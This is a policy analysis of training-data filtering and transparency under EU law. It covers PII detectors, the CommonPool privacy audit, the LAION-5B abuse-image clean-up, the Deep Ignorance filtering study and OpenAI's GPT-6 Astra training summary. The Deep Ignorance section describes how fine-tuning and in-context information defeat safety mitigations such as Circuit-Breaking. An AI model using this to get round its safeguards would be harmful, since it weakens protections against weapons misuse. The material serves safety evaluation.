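Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured both for OpenAI's detector. On English medical text, its recall was 81.8% and its precision 32.4%. In a corpus with 10 million identifiers, it would find 8.18 million and leave 1.82 million. The 8.18 million would be only 32.4% of its 25.2 million matches, so it would also remove about 17.1 million harmless strings. The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of text:

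| Test text | Recall | Precision | Identifiers left | Harmless strings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text with personal data | 84.9% | 86.2% | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Spanish customer support | 80.5% | 53.8% | 2.0 million | 6.9 million |
| English financial documents | 49.0% | 63.8% | 5.1 million | 2.8 million |
| English medical text | 81.8% | 32.4% | 1.8 million | 17.1 million |

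These figures probably overstate the errors in one respect. Uppala counted a match only if it began and ended in exactly the right place, so marking "Dr Jana Novak" instead of "Jana Novak" would count as both a miss and a false match.

In another respect, the test results are too favourable for web text. The test documents are full of personal data, but most web pages contain little, so a detector has many more chances to flag something harmless. If it wrongly flagged one token in 100,000, it would remove 150 million harmless tokens from a corpus of 15 trillion. That is a tiny share of the text, but it could be concentrated in documents full of numbers.

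An imperfect detector still reduces the risk. Suppose a telephone number appears on 20 pages and the detector's recall is 81.8%. If its errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one copy remains, but on average fewer than four copies remain. The model is much less likely to memorise a number that is repeated so few times.

### Detectors across languages

Detectors' accuracy varies more by type of identifier than by language, at least among the large western European languages. On English customer support messages, Uppala found that Privacy Filter had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 for email addresses, 0.92 for telephone numbers, 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. Its overall score on the same kind of text was 0.60 to 0.65 in English, French, German, Spanish and Dutch, and 0.53 in Danish. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that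 combines patterns with a simpler name recogniser, scored 0.43 in English and 0.37 in German and Spanish.

The detector scored much lower on names in news and encyclopaedic text: 0.40 in English, 0.25 in French, 0.05 in Italian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. It may have skipped some names by design, because OpenAI trained it to mark private people and such texts mostly name public ones. But that does not explain why it scored so much lower in Italian than in English. The Ukrainian result suggests that the detector may also do poorly in Bulgarian, which is also written in Cyrillic.

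Training on a small amount of local data may help a lot. Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 100 labelled German messages. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.60 for Privacy Filter without fine-tuning. The comparison favours the older model, since Uppala accepted partial matches from it but not from Privacy Filter. Improvements also vary by language. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), successive versions of a detector raised the F1 score from 0.40 to 0.70 for Swedish but only from 0.58 to 0.63 for Dutch.

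Large language models are much better at recognising sensitive information from context. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared five detectors on 1,000 invented documents in 25 languages. Their most sensitive group included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth:

| Detector | Recall for the most sensitive data | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% | 0.20 |
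| GLiNER | 42% | 0.32 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 0.64 |

The two large language models performed best in every language. They also found most partial identifiers, such as initials or the last digits of an account number, while Presidio found only 2% of them. Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real text does. Privacy Filter's 57% is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it came from broad labels for account and identity numbers, and Privacy Filter has no category for religion.

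### The CommonPool audit

Tests on invented documents cannot show how much personal data remains in a real dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a real dataset, DataComp CommonPool, whose developers had already taken precautions. It contains links to 12.8 billion images from Common Crawl, with captions, and users had downloaded it or its smaller versions more than 2 million times. The developers ran a face detector over the images, and the download software blurs the detected faces unless the user switches this off.

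In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. They used character recognition to read text inside the images, then ran Presidio and keyword searches over that text and the captions. They checked the relevant matches by hand because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers.

The researchers found payment cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. A search for résumés and cover letters produced 3,634 images, 805 of which showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn. From the sample, they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some gave the applicant's disability, religion or criminal record, and others listed children's dates of birth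 or contact details for referees, who probably never agreed to publication.

The researchers also estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million faces. The developers had measured its recall at 90.5%, meaning it missed nearly one face in ten. Amazon's commercial detector reached 93.8% in the same comparison, so using it would have prevented only about a third of the misses. The released dataset also gives the position of every detected face, so anyone who turns off the blurring can extract the faces more easily.

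The audit's findings are a lower bound, since its keyword searches were in English and found only text that matched the keywords. The audit also shows a limit of removing sources. A military document with a person's social security number appeared both on a social media account in that person's name and on a separate image host, so deleting the original post would have left the second copy online.

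### Public figures

The GDPR protects politicians and actors as well as private people, but a model that could not name a head of government would be of little use. The Board says only that developers should consider whether someone is a public figure when they assess what that person can expect. It does not define "public figure" or say which facts a model may learn.

A developer could exempt the names of well-known people from removal by using a list. Hong and colleagues used a list of about 48,000 people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages, and found most of the names in their small sample of CommonPool. Such a list would leave out many mayors, judges and ministers of small countries. It would also exempt the name of a private person who shares it with a footballer.

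Privacy Filter instead uses context to predict whether a name belongs to a private person. De Bourcy and colleagues acknowledge that it can wrongly redact public entities when the context is unclear and miss uncommon names or regional naming conventions. Both errors could mainly affect people from places that the filter's training data covers poorly.

It may be better to decide what to remove by the type of information as well as the person. A prime minister's speeches belong in the training data, but their home address usually does not. Even a public figure's health information is special category data, which the GDPR prohibits processing unless an exception applies. The Apertus filter partly follows this approach by removing some contact details and keeping all names, but this means it also keeps the names of private people.

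### Effects on the model

There is little direct evidence on how redaction affects a model's performance. CommonPool's developers trained image models with and without blurred faces and found similar results on their tests. This finding may not apply to text, because those tests did not depend much on faces, whereas names are central to the meaning of a news story or a biography.

If the same placeholder replaces every name, a sentence about three people becomes "PERSON told PERSON that PERSON had resigned", and the model cannot learn who did what. Numbered placeholders preserve the relationships within a document but don't look like normal writing. Invented names, similar to the invented contact details in Common Corpus, read naturally but can link a real event to someone who had nothing to do with it.

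Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing only some personal information may lead a model to memorise more of what is left. Developers should therefore test the finished model for leaks as well as measure how much they redacted.

### Erasure requests after training

The EDPB acknowledges that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training. If a person asks for their data to be removed, the developer can delete it from the stored dataset and leave it out of the next training run. The developer can also block certain outputs of the current model, but this leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

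Under the Board's draft guidelines, a developer whose model outputs special categories of data should immediately strengthen its filters or restrict the prompts that produce such output. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning, a group of methods that try to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. The draft describes no comparable procedure for other personal data, such as an ordinary telephone number.

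Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the Board's candour about the limits of deletion but argues that the Board's requirements do not always account for those limits. The criticism applies more to the general right to erasure than to sensitive data, for which the Board accepts output filters for now. The right to erasure still exists after training, and developers cannot tell from the draft whether a filter satisfies it.

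Identification is also a problem, because a developer that cannot tell which records belong to the person making a request does not have to comply until that person supplies more information about themselves. The Board suggests opt-out lists that people can join before collection. These would avoid the difficulty of deleting data from a model, but people can only join if they know that the developer exists.

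Apertus shows how an output filter could work for a model that anyone can download. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Apertus*, quotes the model's use policy, which promises a file of hash values (digital fingerprints) for personal data, such as names, that people have asked to have deleted. Companies running the model would compute hashes for parts of its output and remove any part whose hash is in the file. The policy strongly advises them to download and apply the filter every six months. The download page for the first large model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, stated that no output filter was available yet.

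Hashing keeps the file from listing names openly, but anyone can compute the hashes of common names and check which ones appear in it, unless the developers add further protection. An exact hash would miss "J. Novak" or the Czech form "Novákovi", and it would block other people called Jana Novak. Swiss AI also cannot force every user to install the filter.

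## LAION-5B and Deep Ignorance: filtering out illegal and dangerous material

Developers usually discard a whole document or image when its content is illegal or dangerous, rather than redacting parts of it. The AI Act covers illegal material and dangerous material under separate duties.

Every provider must describe in its public summary how it kept out or removed content illegal under EU law. Other laws, such as the criminal law on child sexual abuse material, determine whether a provider may possess such content.

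Text that is legal but could help someone build a weapon falls under Article 55, which requires only providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. Providers that sign the voluntary Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to appropriate safety mitigations. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". A signatory may choose other measures, but they must withstand deliberate attacks and suit how it releases the model. The Code's example of data to filter is data that could cause "undesirable model propensities", such as writing out reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the general wording also covers dangerous knowledge.

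Under Measure 7.3, signatories give the AI Office a report on all their safety mitigations and the limits of each. The public sees at most a summary of that report.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the dataset behind the *Kneschke* copyright case, consists of links to images on the web. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that hundreds of these links led to known child sexual abuse material. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

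Researchers may not search for such images by looking at them. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains how his team worked around this in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team selected the links most likely to lead to abuse images and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
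2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such material and could confirm them.
3. It used the confirmed matches to select further candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre checked the top results.

The team found more than 3,000 suspected items, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The figure usually cited is 1,008, the number of confirmed links that still worked.

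LAION had tried to filter out this material before releasing the dataset, using keywords and its own classifier. Thiel considers some of the keywords badly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model has not learned to recognise. He believes LAION could have removed every known abuse image by working with a child protection organisation. The classifier did mark as probably unsafe most of the images that Thiel's team found. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models could have left out everything with that mark, but they trained on it.

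### The cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports obtaining 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and about 3,000 more from Thiel. In early 2023, it had computed a hash for every image in the dataset to detect whether anyone had swapped the images behind the links, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008.

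Publishing the corrected dataset created a risk that people would compare it with the old one to find the deleted links. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other links whose classifier scores and captions looked suspicious, so only about one in 29,000 of the deleted links matches a known abuse image. Research groups that still hold the old dataset can use the same comparison to clean their copies. A stricter version leaves out 176 million links, or 3% of the dataset, to exclude most pornography as well.

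Each method of finding abuse images has a different weakness:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical copies of known images | Altered copies and all new material |
| Perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA | Known images, even after small changes | New material |
| Classifier | Possible new material | Some abuse images; it also flags lawful ones |
| Keywords | Images with revealing captions | Images with harmless or missing captions |

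LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that many of these links no longer work. The bound applies only to images that its partners knew by July 2024 and that matched their hashes exactly. Before the clean-up, Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what his team had found. About 30% of the links his team checked no longer worked in 2023, but a developer that downloaded the images in 2022 could have trained a model on them.

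The clean-up did not change the models already trained on the dataset, which Thiel thought caused most of the harm. In his report, he recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the platform Hugging Face about eight months later, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel estimated that users had by then built thousands of other models on it.

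Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model trained on lawful pictures of children and lawful pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if every illegal image has been removed from its training data. Thiel therefore suggested that developers leave out either pictures of children or pornography, which removes far more data than deleting a few thousand links.

### What providers disclose about removal

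Providers can learn a lot from hash matching, but Amazon's case shows how little of it reaches the public. In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children 380,000 reports, all of which came from scanning AI training data for known abuse images. The public learned where the reports came from only in January 2026, through a Bloomberg investigation. Until then, many people had assumed the reports were about AI-generated images, as Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

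Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches and acknowledged a high percentage of false positives. A loose threshold is reasonable for filtering, since wrongly deleting a harmless picture barely affects the model. But it works poorly for reporting, because the centre received hundreds of thousands of reports with neither the file nor its hash and could not act on them. A provider could delete every loose match and check more carefully before reporting one.

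The public summaries contain much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes screening measures that "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers, but it gives no figures and does not name the hash lists. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI used all of these methods on this model or only some.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the Dublin research group AIAL, found similar wording in Microsoft's summary. xAI's summary did not mention removing child abuse material. Both are partly due to the template, which requires only a "general description of measures taken". LAION's account shows that a developer can publish the sources and date of its hash lists and the number of matches without revealing where the material is.

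Hash matching also covers only part of what EU law prohibits. It works for child abuse images because specialist organisations keep lists of them. Nobody could keep such a list for defamation, because whether a sentence is lawful can depend on whom it is about.

### The ban on systems that produce abuse material

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because their providers have not added adequate safeguards.

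The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Both figures are more than twice the maximum for an inadequate public summary, so a provider risks a larger fine for what its system produces than for describing its filter poorly.

The ban does not require providers to filter training data. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Both work while people use the system. Like output filters, they do little for a model that anyone can download, so filtering the training data matters more for such models. The Commission may clarify in its guidelines which safeguards are adequate. The draft is open for comments until 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke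 från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Dangerous knowledge is harder to define for a filter than known images are, because much of it comes from ordinary science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a language model trained without certain biology text would lack knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, measured this knowledge with a published set of test questions that stand in for it but are fairly harmless themselves.

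Their filter has two stages:

1. Software searches every document for words on a list, which a language model compiled from scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the training data. This clears about 92% of documents very cheaply.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining 8% and decides which to remove. It can keep, for example, a general biology text that happens to use some of the listed words.

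The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. That share would be smaller for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends only on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also rises with the number of parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, it would be about 0.08%.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. For the first 500 billion tokens, the two filtered models in the main comparison used the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. In the final phase, one model continued with the list alone, which removed 9.4%, while the other added the classifier, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the word list alone, which is cruder than the two-stage filter and discards more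 harmless text.

The researchers had to measure the effect of filtering carefully, because models can guess well on multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The researchers saw no loss on ordinary tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

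### Resistance to tampering

Developers can also suppress dangerous knowledge after training. Deep Ignorance compares filtering with Circuit-Breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two worked about equally well before any fine-tuning. But anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and Circuit-Breaking soon failed even after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, over ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood.

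This result is directly relevant to Measure 5.1, under which mitigations should withstand fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

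Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, so a chatbot with web search could still use information that was missing from its training data. Adding Circuit-Breaking helped, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the relevant text. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could take advantage of this weakness by letting only vetted scientists connect the model to a database of the removed material.

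The method also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on particular documents. If they are right, filtering may be less effective against the propensities in the Code's example than against dangerous knowledge.

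The models in the study are also far smaller than those the duty covers. By the usual rule of thumb, each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than 0.25% of the threshold for systemic risk. A much more capable model might work out some of the removed facts from the science left in its training data. Removing one document in twelve with a word list could also have damaged the models' knowledge of specialised but harmless subjects in ways the tests missed.

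### What developers report about their own models

Several large developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, mentioned in 2025 that they filter harmful content from pre-training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists data filtering among the common ways to limit a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published a score for its weapons filter, but the score measures how well the classifier sorts documents, not what the company removed from the training data of a model it sells.

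In its 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that it applied "safety filtering" to public datasets but does not explain the term, which could mean removing pornography, information about weapons or something else.

Neither "Deep Ignorance" nor OpenAI's summary attributes this filtering to EU rules. Anthropic described filtering in May 2025, two months before the final Code appeared, which also suggests other motives, although drafts were already circulating. The rules may have more influence on what developers record than on whether they filter. A signatory that relies on filtering has to explain to the AI Office how the filtering works and where it fails, and the public accounts leave out this information.

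## OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra, field by field

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026. The public summary of its training data is dated 2 September, is seven pages long and follows the European Commission's template. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

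OpenAI was slower with GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began to apply. The document accompanying the model described the training data only very briefly. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that this did not remotely resemble what the template requires.

### The template and OpenAI's entries

The template has three parts, on general information, data sources and data processing. The table sets its main fields beside the entries by OpenAI:

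| Field | What the provider should enter | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Names of all versions covered; any earlier model it modifies | GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle"; not a modification |
| Size | One of three bands for each type of content | The top band for each: over 10 trillion tokens, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video |
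| Latest collection date | Month and year | "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" |
| Languages | Languages covered, especially official EU languages | Strong in English, with "substantial representation" of EU languages |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, without a link or versions; broad text, image, speech and video datasets |
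| Licensed data | Yes or no; types of content | "Other", with a note on partnerships |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise the nature of the content and its languages | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled data | Crawlers, their behaviour, period, content and top domains | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; categories of websites |
| User data | Whether it came from this model or from other products | None from Astra; some from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
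| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that produced it; information about others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Other sources | A description | Data that OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals created |
| Opt-outs | Measures and protocols | Code signatory; GPTBot follows robots.txt |
| Illegal content | A general description of measures | Filters and classifiers that it "may" use |

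The entry for the model's name refers to "all subsequent releases" but does not make clear which later models that includes. Under the European Commission's explanatory notice, several versions can share a summary if its content would be identical for each, but the summary must specify the versions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and readers cannot tell whether the summary covers it. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might present new models as incremental updates to prolong the transition period for older ones. Presenting a new model as an update could also let a provider avoid writing a new summary.

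If a provider trains a released model on further data that changes the summary's content, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### Sizes and dates

The size bands are wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on a laptop, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens and would probably fall into the same band as Astra.

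OpenAI's comments on audio and video are more informative. Astra produces only text, and OpenAI says it used recordings partly as transcripts, captions and metadata. A podcaster's words may therefore be in the training text even if the model never processed the sound. A transcript can also be a copy of a protected work, in which case OpenAI would need permission or a copyright exception to use it.

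OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of collection for crawled data, but it was founded in December 2015 and introduced GPTBot, the only crawler it names, in 2023. This field covers pages that a provider crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf, while archives such as Common Crawl belong under public datasets. OpenAI may have obtained older pages from another crawler or entered an archive in the wrong field. Either way, website owners cannot find out who fetched the early pages or whether that crawler obeyed robots.txt.

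Crawling ended in about May 2026, but some data may date from August, four weeks before the release. Artificial Analysis lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so OpenAI probably used the latest data for fine-tuning. The August entry is also loosely worded, and read literally, it gives a latest date for only some of the data.

### When a provider must name a public dataset

A provider must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type used in training. The provider measures each dataset after filtering and may not split it to stay below the threshold. If a provider uses 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. The provider then does not have to name a dataset that filtering shrinks from 500 billion tokens to 200 billion.

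OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but names only Common Crawl, and only as a source of text. This list can be correct only if no image, audio or video dataset exceeded 3% of the total for its type. OpenAI would then have needed at least 34 datasets of each of these types, because 33 at 3% each add up to only 99%. It may have used that many, but if it did not, the list is incomplete.

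The missing Common Crawl versions matter because the archive consists of separate snapshots. A newspaper that blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2024 would want to know whether OpenAI used snapshots from before then. AIAL criticises most providers for this omission, since nobody can look up which pages were in an unspecified snapshot. The template gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset and calls for a link or, if there is none, the approximate collection dates. A provider that used only part of a dataset should also explain how it selected that part.

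The Common Crawl entry appears to be standard text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* contain the same sentence with a different model name. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI used newer snapshots for Astra or filtered them differently.

### Opt-outs in other people's datasets

OpenAI put its most useful information about opt-outs in an optional comment on public datasets. It says there that it takes steps to apply opt-outs, including robots.txt rules for GPTBot, to public web datasets where they are available for the domains in those datasets. This goes beyond what Measure 1.3 of the Code requires.

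OpenAI's approach resembles the Apertus filter but is probably narrower, because that filter also counted blocks against other AI crawlers. Checking only for blocks against GPTBot would still catch most opted-out text, judging by the Apertus developers' count.

OpenAI does not give the date of the robots.txt files it checked or say how much text it removed. The owner of a website that blocked GPTBot in 2025 therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI also removed the site's pages from a 2019 snapshot.

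In the field for opt-outs, OpenAI describes only GPTBot's behaviour. It does not mention TDMRep, photo metadata or any other signal besides robots.txt. The template encourages providers to link to a summary of their copyright policy, but OpenAI does not.

### How long the list of domains would be

For crawled data, the provider should list the domains in the top 10%, ranked by the amount of content it scraped. Only domains whose content it used in training count. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The lengths for crawls of different sizes are:

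| Domains used in training | List from a large provider | List from a small or medium-sized one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 million | 2 million | 1,000 |

OpenAI does not disclose how many domains it crawled. If it crawled 20 million, its list would contain 2 million names. The list would fill 40,000 pages at 50 names per page, but at about 15 characters per name it would be a file of only 30 megabytes. The template allows providers to publish the list as a download.

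Such a list would cover most of the text, because a few websites supply much more than the rest. A rough assumption is that the second-largest domain supplies half as much text as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The 2 million listed domains would then account for about 87% of the text, and a small firm's 1,000 domains for about 43%.

OpenAI entered categories instead, such as research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. News sites are not among the categories, although they are the template's first example of a website type. A newspaper publisher cannot tell whether OpenAI left news out or included it under general interest.

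OpenAI's entry hardly meets the requirement to list domain names. The template and a footnote in the explanatory notice both call for them, with "example.com" as the model, and the European Commission's FAQ refers to a list of the top 10% of all scraped domains. OpenAI could defend the entry by pointing out that the notice also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". By August 2026, AIAL had found no provider that named the websites it crawled.

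Even a full list would leave out 90% of domains. For these, the notice recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used content from a particular domain. OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* has a form for customers who want technical documentation and for complaints under the Copyright chapter, but does not list questions about individual domains among the form's purposes.

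### A US piracy list under a European measure

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The exclusion depends on a website's status at the time of crawling. An EU web page is to link to the relevant official lists, according to the text of the Code reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

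OpenAI instead uses the Notorious Markets List of the US Trade Representative (USTR) "as a signal" when it decides which websites to exclude. The USTR released the latest edition, the *2025 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy* (2026), on 3 March. It lists 69 markets, of which 32 are physical and only 37 are online, according to MLex's *US Trade Representative releases 2025 Notorious Markets List* (2026). The review's online entries include the file-sharing site 1337X.

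The USTR chooses markets from nominations and considers reported piracy or counterfeiting that harms American creators and companies (Piracy Monitor, *US Trade Rep releases 2025 Review of Notorious Markets*). According to a US government page on the *Notorious Markets List*, some of the markets only "may merit further investigation". The law firm Dinsmore therefore advises readers not to treat the list as a legal determination (*Piracy Moves in Real Time. Your Enforcement Strategy Should Too*).

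The US list can easily miss a website that Measure 1.2 covers. If a Danish court found that a site with pirated Danish e-books infringed copyright persistently and on a commercial scale, signatories would have to avoid it, but the site might be too small to concern the USTR. OpenAI may also use European lists, but it mentions none, so its entry does not show that it follows Measure 1.2. The word "signal" also suggests that OpenAI does not automatically exclude every listed site.

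One advantage of the US list is that it can include a website before any court has ruled. The Swedish anti-piracy organisation Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the draft let AI companies scrape a pirate site until a court or authority recognised it as one. The final text kept the recognition requirement. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* also criticises the condition that the infringement be on a commercial scale.

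OpenAI goes further than Measure 1.2 requires by also applying the list to public datasets and using it to filter the training data after collection. This filtering can remove pages that GPTBot fetched before their site was listed. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar on lawful access, a provider could still infringe copyright by copying from an obvious pirate site that is not on any list.

### Licensed, private and user data

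The template lets providers answer only yes or no to whether they have licensed data from rightsholders. OpenAI added a third answer, "Other". It explains that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content to users, access to non-public material such as archives, or both, and that it does not enter partnerships solely to get public data.

OpenAI does not explain why it avoided a plain yes. One possible reason is that a market for training licences could count against the text and data mining exception under the three-step test. OpenAI's wording makes it harder to cite the partnerships as evidence of such a market for public web pages.

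The entry on other private datasets is even less informative. OpenAI obtained text, images, audio and video from third parties, but does not say which languages the data contains or whether it includes personal data or copyrighted works. The template calls for this information even when the provider keeps the datasets secret.

The template separates user data into conversations with the model itself and data collected through the provider's other products. OpenAI answered no to the first category for Astra, as expected for a model the public could not yet use. But OpenAI may train on what individuals enter in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, depending on their settings and opt-outs, so users' conversations with older models can become training data for the next one. The entry does not say how much of this data there is or what period it covers.

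### Synthetic data from earlier models

OpenAI is more specific about synthetic data. It names three earlier models that generated some of this data and lists its purposes, which include reasoning, coding, safety and following instructions. It also uses specialised models to produce examples in languages and subjects for which real data is scarce.

These entries show that Astra depends indirectly on the training data of older models, although OpenAI trained it as a new model. If GPT-5.5 learned from a newspaper's articles, some of what it learned may have reached Astra through synthetic text, even if the newspaper had opted out by the time OpenAI collected Astra's web data. The template therefore calls for links to the earlier models' summaries. OpenAI provides no links, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) reports finding a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but none for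 the Sol and Terra versions.

OpenAI does not name the third-party models. The template requires names only for general-purpose models on the market, so the omission may be permissible if the models are specialised. But the provider should then describe those models' training data, if known, to the extent that rightsholders need the information. Otherwise, a company could avoid disclosing a source by training a small unreleased model on it and using only that model's output.

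Axios reports that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. If those models scored Astra's answers and OpenAI used the scores in training, the template counts the scores as synthetic data too. OpenAI does not mention such feedback in the summary.

### Trade secrets and rightsholders' objections

A recital of the AI Act requires the summary to be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and to take account of trade secrets. The European Commission therefore set a different level of detail for each type of source. Providers disclose most about public datasets, since their contents are already public. They disclose little about licensed data because the rightsholders who signed the contracts already know about it. They can withhold the exact mix of sources and their curation methods, since these might help competitors.

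The reasoning about licensed data works for a publisher that signs a contract, but less well for its journalists, who may still own rights in their articles and may not know about the deal. The European Federation of Journalists (2025) and other media and creative organisations criticised the final template after repeatedly asking for more detailed disclosure.

Rightsholders need the detail because they carry the burden of proof. Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* says they must prove in court that a provider used their work and infringed their rights, and doubts how far the summary will help. OpenAI's categories of websites would give a claimant very little to start from. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the whole summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

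The trade-secret argument is much stronger for the mix of sources than for domain names. A competitor that knew how much code, mathematics and news to use, and how often to repeat each, could avoid expensive experiments. A competitor would learn little from the names of the largest websites, since it can find most of them in Common Crawl. A provider could also list the domains alphabetically to hide their ranking. The Commission had already considered trade secrets when it chose the 10% threshold, so a provider can hardly rely on them again to withhold the list.

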